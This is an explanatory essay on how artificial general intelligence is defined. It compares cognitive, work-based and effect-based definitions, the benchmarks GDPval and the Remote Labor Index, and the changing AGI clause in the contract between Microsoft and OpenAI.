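# Defining AGI by its effect on the economy and society

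## What a definition of AGI can measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system whose abilities are general in the way a person's are, whereas most software does only one or a few things. Several companies say they intend to build it, and researchers, investors and governments try to forecast when it will arrive, but they have never agreed on what would count as AGI. Some definitions describe the machine's mental abilities, while others describe the jobs it could do or what happens to the economy once people use it.

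Researchers disagree widely about whether GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that GPT-4 and its rivals already were AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn a new task from a few examples. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), also treated breadth as crucial, but put such models at its lowest level of AGI, "Emerging AGI", because they were not reliably correct. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), gave GPT-4 a score of 27 percent on a scale where only 100 percent is AGI.

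People who disagree about whether GPT-4 was AGI can all accept that it wrote decent short essays, made mistakes in mathematics and retained nothing from one conversation to the next. They disagree about whether breadth is enough for AGI, and no further experiment on GPT-4 would settle that.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried about what would happen to the balance of power if machines could build weapons without human labour. By his definition, an AGI must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

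So the definition included the comparison with the brain, the mental abilities and the usefulness at work from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) quotes Gubrud's sentence without the words "industrial or military", which obscures the third part and makes the definition sound much more like psychology than it was.

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud also expected molecular manufacturing, and even more so advanced AI, to make wage labour and global markets "evaporate as the organizing principles of the world system". His definition of AGI does not include this forecast, so a machine that met his three conditions would be AGI even if nobody lost a job.

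AI researchers took no notice of Gubrud's paper. A few years later Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, needed a title for a book about machines that could think broadly. He disliked "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle had used for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues date the suggestion to 2001, but *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an informal timeline, gives 2002.

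Goertzel's book described AGI as AI systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a range of complex problems in different settings, and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". "General" primarily distinguished these systems from "narrow AI", such as programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. Most AI work was on narrow programs. Goertzel's definition doesn't mention industry or the military.

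### Three kinds of definition

A cognitive definition of AGI, such as Goertzel's, measures the range of mental abilities a system has or how well it learns new ones.

A work-based definition measures the share of human jobs or paid tasks that a system could do. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes a 2005 proposal by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, with an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines could do acceptably. The best-known definition of this kind, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

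An effect-based definition defines AGI by what AI has done, or would do, to the economy or society. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its overview, *AGI*, lists two effect-based thresholds: $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10 percent a year. It also lists the related idea of transformative AI, which means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

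In ordinary conversation people switch between cognitive, work-based and effect-based definitions of AGI, presumably because they expect a system to meet all three at about the same time. But a system might meet the first two without meeting the third. Suppose a company trains a system that matches an educated adult in every mental ability and could do nearly any desk job at expert level, but keeps it on its own servers while lawyers work out who would be liable for its actions. The company has built AGI under a cognitive or work-based definition, but not under an effect-based one, because the system has not yet changed the economy or society.

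Suppose instead that ten thousand narrow programs, each useless outside its own niche, together run most of the world's laboratories and factories, and output rises sharply. This clearly counts as AGI under an effect-based definition, but it clearly doesn't under a cognitive one, because no general system is involved. Whether it meets a work-based definition depends on whether a collection of programs can count as "a system", which definitions tend not to specify.

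### Levels of AGI

In the DeepMind paper, Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine earlier definitions and tests, including Gubrud's and Searle's. They wanted a definition to concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, which leaves consciousness out. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should be based on a system's potential rather than its deployment, use tasks that people value in real life, and set out stages rather than a single endpoint.

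The result is a grid. One axis is generality, with two values: narrow, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general, for a wide range of non-physical ones. The other axis is performance. Above a level zero for things that are not AI, such as a calculator, it runs:

1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
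4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than every human.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated superhuman in the narrow column but is not AGI of any degree. In the general column, a system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging at most other tasks, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think the second level, Competent AGI, best fits what most people had meant by the term "AGI". They place OpenAI's threshold for AGI two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

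The percentiles compare a machine, on each task, only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for one task but sets a severe standard across most tasks, because a person who could match the median translator, the median tax adviser and the median programmer would be very unusual. Depending on the task list, perhaps no human would qualify as a Competent AGI.

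Morris and colleagues offer no task list or benchmark. They also decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but below 100 percent. Their generality axis has only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this split because it hides degrees of generality, of which they propose five.

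The principle about potential matters most for the economic definitions. If AGI means machines that have replaced a certain share of workers, it can't exist until somebody deploys them, whereas if it means machines that are able to replace that share, a demonstration is enough. Morris and colleagues choose the second meaning, arguing that deployment involves legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to what the technology can do. They object that OpenAI's wording seems to require deployment because it depends on economic value being realised, and that some things we associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no well-defined price.

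A system's potential is also hard to define, because what it "can do" may depend on who is using it. The same paper rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people can. With ordinary users it may have been only Competent, because good prompts were hard enough to write that people sold them to one another.

### A Definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition of AGI that would produce a number. They count a system as AGI once it at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth of its mental skills and its command of them. They took the list of those skills from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people large batteries of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well or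 badly. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one now follow it.

From the theory come ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent, and under each a set of narrow abilities with example questions. The questions are often easy for people. One asks the system to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. Another asks which shape is a rotated copy of a given one. The framework has no fixed dataset, on purpose: anyone can test a system by hand against the descriptions, using the best tests available at the time. These were the scores in October 2025, in percentage points:

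| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores in each row are more useful than the totals. Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Both models scored zero at storing new long-term memories, and neither earned any of the points for avoiding made-up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". A model with perfect scores in nine rows and a zero in the tenth would total 90 percent but would not meet the definition of AGI.

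Equal weighting is meant to reward breadth, but it is a choice, and different weights would have produced a different headline result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, argues that the psychological theory doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AI, but the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the pass mark do, and their makers should disclose them as choices. It also finds it unclear whether a system passes if it performs only when someone prompts it.

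Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. GPT-5's 57 percent therefore does not mean that it could do 57 percent of jobs, or 57 percent of any one job. Nor does the score show how much a missing ability would limit a system's usefulness at work. An employer might get a great deal of work out of a system with no long-term memory by giving it the files again every morning, or the lack of memory might make it unsuitable for most positions, since people learn a job by doing it.

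Even cognitive definitions of AGI compare systems with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults skilled at each task, and Hendrycks and colleagues use one well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind and including Legg and Morris, propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Each system would take the same private tests as the people in the sample and receive a percentile for each of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. They do not combine the ten into one score. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty, but they consider existing public tests too patchy to establish that.

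### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the French computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks much of this measures the wrong thing. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes him as saying, "Measuring task-specific skill is not a good proxy for intelligence". He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what was built into it, how much experience it has had, and how much the new problems differ from the old ones.

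If one program needs a hundred games to learn chess and another needs a hundred million to play equally well, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's account, but no test of playing strength could reveal the difference. He applies this reasoning to the work-based definition of AGI, arguing that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because a developer could in principle automate one job at a time by buying enough training data for each.

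In his own test, described in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, a system sees a few grids of coloured squares and has to work out the pattern and complete a new grid. The test is designed so that nobody can prepare for the particular puzzle. Critics doubt that this escapes the problem. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that there was nothing general about such a specific test. In early 2025, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, o3, did very well on it, costing about $30 a puzzle in a low-compute setting and about $3,000 in a high-compute one. Systems with that much computing power can sometimes generate many candidate answers and pick the best. This makes efficiency hard to test for, because developers can spend more on computing instead of making a system more efficient.

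The objection applies only partly to the other cognitive definitions. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues reserve some of their hundred points for novel reasoning and for storing new memories. But they give many of the other points, especially those for knowledge and mathematics, for what a system already has. Someone concerned with wages has little reason to care how a machine learned to do the accounts, as long as it can do them.

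### Capability, deployment, transformation

Definitions also differ in when they can be met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, separates three stages. The first is capability, when a system with the required abilities exists, probably inside the company that made it. The second is deployment, when people use it widely in products and daily work. The third is transformation, which begins when productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states measurably change.

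The gap between a technology's capability and its economic effects can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A capable enough system might also help deploy itself. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

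Cognitive definitions belong to the first stage, as do work-based definitions that refer to what a system could do. If a work-based definition refers instead to what a system does, it belongs to the second stage, and the same machine might not meet it until years later. Growth thresholds and definitions of transformative AI belong to the third stage. A profit threshold falls between the second and third, because it depends on enough customers paying, which can happen well before any effect appears in national statistics.

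One reason to wait for the later stages is that broad, real-world capability may be hard to verify in a laboratory, as Sarma and colleagues concede. Wide use also tests a system in ways that nobody can prepare it for. But use depends on more than capability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions around it. If that spread stalls, an observer at the third stage cannot easily tell a weak system from a capable one that hospitals, for example, are not allowed to buy.

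### Growth rates and doubling times

The usual measure of the third stage is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Economists adjust growth for inflation, so if spending rises by 5 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, the economy has grown by about 2 percent.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in output over time. At a steady yearly rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is written as a fraction (0.02 for 2 percent).

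| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after 35 years, from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | about 35 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 28 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | about 9,700 |

If the economy grows 2 percent a year, a person might see it double twice in a lifetime. At 30 percent a year, it doubles in less than three years.

A growth rate is an imperfect test for AGI because it includes growth from every cause. China grew at around 10 percent a year for long stretches before modern AI existed, by moving people from farms into factories and adopting technology that richer countries already had. A threshold for the whole world is harder to reach through this kind of catching up, but a rebound from a deep slump could still produce a year or two of unusually high growth. Anyone who defines AGI by growth therefore also needs a way to show that AI caused it, and has to wait until the growth statistics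 have been compiled.

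## OpenAI's Charter and the test of economically valuable work

A work-based definition avoids two problems with using growth figures, which are that they lag behind the technology and have many causes. Researchers can test whether a machine can do a job before any employer buys it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses a work-based definition, but Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, had proposed a similar one in 2005.

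### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson's "employment test" scores machines by the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs from a list of American job classifications. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and marriage counsellor, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of those. He replied that humans do all of them, and asked what his colleagues thought "human-level" meant.

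Eight of the 22 jobs are plainly manual, so software without a robot body could do at most 14. The security guard, the tour guide and the shop assistant generally have to be there in person too, which leaves 11, or half. If the test required software to do most of the jobs, the result could depend on how we classify these three.

Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, but later in the same article he required only the capability to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggests drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each. MIRI concedes that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass all the exams, but argues that an AGI could train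 for each job much faster than a person can.

Nilsson claimed that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most paid tasks. The converse does not follow, since a collection of special-purpose programs could also do them. Nilsson explicitly wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the jobs, but measuring the fraction of jobs done would not distinguish such systems from a collection of special-purpose programs. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) still adopted his goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought human intelligence was too varied for any detailed scale, and a practical, high-level goal was the best they could agree on.

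The test also counts only paid jobs. It includes a nursery worker's job, but not a father looking after his own children, though he does much the same work. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that this ignores unpaid work and the unnoticed parts of paid work, and so makes whole occupations look easier to automate than they are.

### The wording of the Charter

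OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but does not explain any of the words in this definition. The definition matters because OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's concern for safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The term AGI later mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft too.

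A system can presumably be "highly autonomous" even if someone checks its work, since most employees are supervised too. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) offers one workable rule, under which the AI has completed a piece of work if a human only gives it a brief quality check, but not if a human must substantially revise it. The length of the work also matters, because a system might write a good memo alone but fail at a three-month project. METR's working definition of AGI requires a system to handle complex projects that last months.

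Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that company definitions could be comparing machines with the best human at a task, a random one or an average one. These standards differ greatly for skilled work. Most adults cannot draft a merger agreement at all, so a machine that beats a random adult at it may still be useless to a law firm. In a definition about economic value, the natural comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work.

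"Outperform" could refer to quality alone or to quality for the price. Suppose a translation program is slightly worse than a professional and costs a hundredth as much. It might take most of the market without outperforming professionals on quality. Nilsson would count it if the translations were acceptable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, avoided the ambiguity by asking about machines that work "better and more cheaply" than people.

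Whether an AI can do "most" work depends on the unit used to measure work. For example, an economy might have six care workers, who each work 20 hours a week and earn $20,000 a year, and four lawyers, who each work 50 hours a week and earn $120,000 a year. An AI then learns to do everything the lawyers do.

| Unit | Share the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 percent |
| Hours | about 63 percent |
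| Wages | 80 percent |

The AI does most of the work measured by hours or wages, but not measured by jobs. Counting tasks would give yet another answer. An AI that could do four-fifths of the tasks in every job, but not the rest, would do most of the tasks without being able to do any job in full.

The Charter also does not specify whether physical work counts. On a plain reading it does, since work such as roofing is economically valuable, so robots would have to do some physical work unless desk work alone adds up to "most". Other organisations limit which work counts. Google DeepMind refers to "most cognitive tasks", as Fletcher and Khan note, and METR's working definition covers only non-physical work. OpenAI has never added such a limit to the Charter's definition.

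OpenAI has not always used the Charter's definition either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a definition based on cognitive ability rather than the value of work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit humanity but does not define the term.

### The Economic Turing Test

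Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, favours the Economic Turing Test, which settles several of these questions. He described it in a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), and said he had not invented it. An employer takes on an agent for a particular job, on a contract of one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed the test for that role.

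To extend the test from one role to the whole economy, Mann proposes a "market basket of jobs", like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Once AI can pass the test for about half of the jobs, weighted by money, he would say we have transformative AI. He prefers that term to AGI, although it usually means a change in society that has already happened, and his threshold is based on what machines could do in jobs. Mann expects the change to follow, perhaps slowly because institutions are "sticky", and does not think the exact threshold matters much.

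This test is much easier to apply than the Charter's definition. Employers, who are spending their own money, decide what performance is good enough. The contract sets a minimum for autonomy, and "most" is measured in wages. But an employer can mistake a machine for a person only when the work is done remotely, so either the basket of jobs leaves out work such as nursing and roofing, or the test requires robots that can pass for people. Good performance over a month also doesn't rule out a serious failure in the second year.

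Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, had earlier suggested testing what AI can do in the world by whether it can make money, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). This test is simpler to score than a basket of jobs but far less informative about the breadth of an AI's abilities, because a program might earn the million with one narrow skill.

### When prices change

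The Charter's definition falls between cognitive and effect-based definitions. It measures ability, provided that "outperform" refers to what systems could do, but it weights each ability by its market value. An AI gets credit for learning to do payroll, which employers pay for, but almost none for learning to compose palindromes.

An advantage of this test is that OpenAI can point to what people pay for, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues have to defend giving ten points to each of ten mental abilities. The drawback is that AI changes what people pay for.

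Suppose an economy produces 100 units of value a year, and AI learns to do tasks that account for 60 of them. Competition then pushes the price of those tasks down by 95 percent, while people buy the same quantities as before. The automated tasks are now worth 60 × 0.05 = 3. The rest are still worth 40, so the total is 43, and AI's share is 3 ÷ 43, or about 7 percent.

So the same AI, doing the same tasks, does most of the economically valuable work at the old prices and very little of it at the new ones. Its share fell because it was so good at the work that the work became cheap. This raises the question of whether it stopped being AGI, even though the AI itself did not change.

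People would probably buy more of something that had become twenty times cheaper, which could raise the AI's share. But for the automated tasks to be worth more than the other 40 units, quantities would have to rise more than thirteenfold (40 ÷ 3). That is imaginable for software or translation, but less so for tax returns. If wages in the remaining human jobs rose at the same time, quantities would have to rise even more.

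The obvious remedy is to fix a base year. We list the work that people paid for in, say, 2018, weight it by what they paid then, and keep the list and weights even if prices change. The share of the work done by the AI in the example then stays at 60 percent.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, use a measure built on the same principle, which they call "autoflation". They take a fixed bundle of projects and compute

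autoflation = 1 − (cost of doing each project in the cheapest way that works) ÷ (cost of having humans do them all).

If no AI can complete a project, the calculation uses the human's price. In the example above, autoflation would be 1 − 43/100, or 57 percent. However cheap the AI became, the figure could never exceed 60 percent, because the projects it can complete account for only 60 percent of the total at base-year prices.

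A fixed basket becomes outdated, however. One from 1800 would consist mostly of farm work, and a machine that mastered all of it would be of little use to most modern employers. A fixed basket also omits kinds of work that appear later, possibly including the work people move into because AI has taken over their old work. Statisticians deal with this by updating their baskets periodically, but each update would give the automated tasks their new, tiny weights, and the original problem would return. A stable threshold therefore requires choosing one year and keeping it, and OpenAI's Charter does not name one.

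### GDPval

OpenAI eventually built a test of economically valuable work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that earn the most in total and are mainly digital. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. The 44 occupations they chose together earn $3 trillion a year. The sector shares and wages are from 2024, which is in effect the base year.

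Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's deliverable with a human expert's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok, xAI's model, sometimes referred to itself by name.

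Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in this first round. Graders rated 47.6 percent of its deliverables as good as or better than the human's. OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 39 percent for GPT-5.

A win rate near half sounds like a machine that could take over half the work, but it isn't, because somebody has to find out which half. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a task takes when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is not good enough:

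expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* the time for review, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, *M* was under five minutes, *R* was 109 minutes and *H* was 404 minutes. With *w* at 0.39, the total comes to about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the expert would have finished sooner working alone.

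This may underrate the model. The formula treats every loss as worthless, but when other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". It also leaves out the time that firms spend reviewing human work. But about 3 percent of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and the formula ignores the harm these could do.

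The tasks are also more clearly specified than real ones. An office worker often has to figure out what the boss wants and which of last year's files are relevant, but the GDPval requests supply this information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, leaving out such guidance, GPT-5 did worse.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, appeared in October 2025, the same month as GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished work from freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, and added some projects from elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects comes with the original brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects cover fields such as game development, architecture, product design, video and data analysis.

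Trained evaluators compared the AI's version with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Detailed checklists had worked poorly in trials because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
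|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A task that an expert wrote from experience | A complete freelance project |
| Median time for a human | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Graders' question | Which deliverable is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this in place of the human's? |
| Agreement between graders | 71 percent | above 94 percent |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6 percent | 2.5 percent |

Both scores are for 2025 models, and neither shows what models of late 2026 can do. The gap between them is still instructive because both tests used paid work, human professionals and AI models from the same year.

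### Why the results differ so much

Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately looked beyond software, research and writing, where AI was already fairly good, because freelancers sell many other kinds of work. They regard GDPval as a test of activities that many professions share, such as writing and web search. They think a high score on it shows that AI could help many workers, but not that it could deliver a whole project. They also left out back-end programming because their evaluation platform could not handle it, which may have lowered the agents' scores.

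Length also matters. Even within GDPval, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A project usually has several parts, and one bad part can ruin it. If a project consisted of five independent tasks and an AI did each well enough 47.6 percent of the time, it would get all five right 2.4 percent of the time (0.476⁵). The close match with the actual score is a coincidence, and real tasks aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the two results need not contradict each other.

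Disagreement among graders also makes a weak system look better than it is, because when graders compare two deliverables, random differences in taste move the score towards 50 percent. Graders agreed far more often on the Remote Labor Index, but partly because nearly all the work failed, and obvious failures such as a broken video are easy to agree on.

Patwardhan and colleagues value an hour of work at the median American wage for the occupation, which averages about $54, while Mazeika and colleagues use what the freelancers reported, about $22. A definition of AGI that weights work by its monetary value would therefore count an hour of the first kind more than twice as much as an hour of the second. A system that did well on GDPval tasks and badly on freelance projects would then look closer to doing "most economically valuable work" than it would if all hours counted equally.

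A system could get full marks on both tests without meeting the Charter's definition. Both tests exclude physical work, and in both the system receives its instructions at the start and submits a finished product at the end. Neither test covers talking to people, which takes up much of the day for the receptionist, the sales engineer and the marriage counsellor on Nilsson's list.

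## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

From 2019 until April 2026, some of what Microsoft got from OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. People usually call these terms "the AGI clause", although the companies rewrote them several times. The companies have published some versions, but others are known only from press reports.

### Pre-AGI technologies

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed the money for computing. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product would cover the costs but change the company's focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to.

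The same announcement described AGI in cognitive terms, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one human. Its example was a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract instead defines AGI in the Charter's words about economically valuable work. A machine with the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach might meet the announcement's description but not the contract's definition, since very few people earn a living from physics, mathematics or composing.

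According to OpenAI's website, the board of its nonprofit would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The board had six members when VentureBeat reported on the arrangement. The website also stated that AGI was excluded from Microsoft's licences "and other commercial terms", so OpenAI could limit Microsoft's rights by a vote of its own board.

Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology to itself or sell it to whomever it liked. Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2025, would have had no right to the new systems. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The possibility gave OpenAI leverage even without a declaration. But OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI, because it relied on Microsoft for money and computing, and a disputed declaration could have put both at risk.

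### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a much more specific test for AGI. The agreement was undisclosed, and the report cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the key sentence. OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

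The $100 billion figure comes from OpenAI's corporate structure. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn, and $100 billion was roughly what the early investors would receive if they all reached their caps. The threshold therefore makes some sense as a repayment term, under which Microsoft keeps its rights until OpenAI's technology is good enough to earn those investors their full capped returns. It makes less sense as a measure of intelligence, because higher caps would have put the same technology further from AGI.

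The reported test concerns the ability to generate $100 billion in profits, and OpenAI would not necessarily have had to earn them first, though people often summarise it as "AGI is when OpenAI makes $100 billion". The difference matters because OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

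It is also unclear whether the profit test replaced the Charter's definition or was added to it. Willison takes the sentence to mean that AGI now arrives whenever OpenAI's systems can generate the profits. The Decoder describes the profits as a condition added to outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. The sentence fits either reading, because "only when" makes the profits necessary but not sufficient.

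A program that can only design medicines but earns OpenAI $100 billion in profit would be AGI if profit is the whole test, though not if the system must also outperform humans at most work. The reported sentence also sets no time limit, so a product could reach $100 billion by earning $5 billion a year for 20 years, which a fairly ordinary business can do.

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can do nearly every job, and gives it away. The system earns nothing, so it would never qualify as AGI under a test of profits earned. It might still qualify under the reported wording, because OpenAI could have charged for it. But if a competitor released an equally good system a month later, the price OpenAI could charge might fall close to the cost of running the system. The system would then no longer be able to generate $100 billion, even though it could still do all the same jobs.

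Fletcher and Khan raise the related question of what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit. They ask whether the parties would need evidence that the AI itself had created new economic value, or could just subtract a product's costs from its income. The second method is much easier, but it credits the AI with whatever the brand and the sales staff contributed.

The Decoder also mentions a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. If that is right, the 2023 agreement had already weakened the clause, and Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration of AGI than OpenAI's website implied. The source's account is hard to reconcile with later reports that a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access.

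### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it needed Microsoft's consent. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish the conversion by the end of the year, so Microsoft was in a strong position to ask for changes.

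The companies announced the new terms on 28 October in a joint statement that OpenAI (2025) published. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. The statement did not name the experts or explain who would choose them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that it was also unclear which definition of AGI the panel would use.

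The panel got most of the attention, but Microsoft also secured terms that meant it would lose much less if the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. The table compares these terms with the ones that followed in April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
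| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The restructuring also left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the new company, which further reduced what it would lose from a declaration. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, or $20 of every $100. If a verified declaration had stopped the payments, OpenAI would have kept that $20, and Microsoft's share of it as an owner would have been $5.40. Microsoft would therefore have lost $14.60, leaving tax aside.

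A declaration of AGI might even have helped Microsoft in one respect. The new terms let it pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, thresholds on computing power applied to its models until somebody declared AGI.

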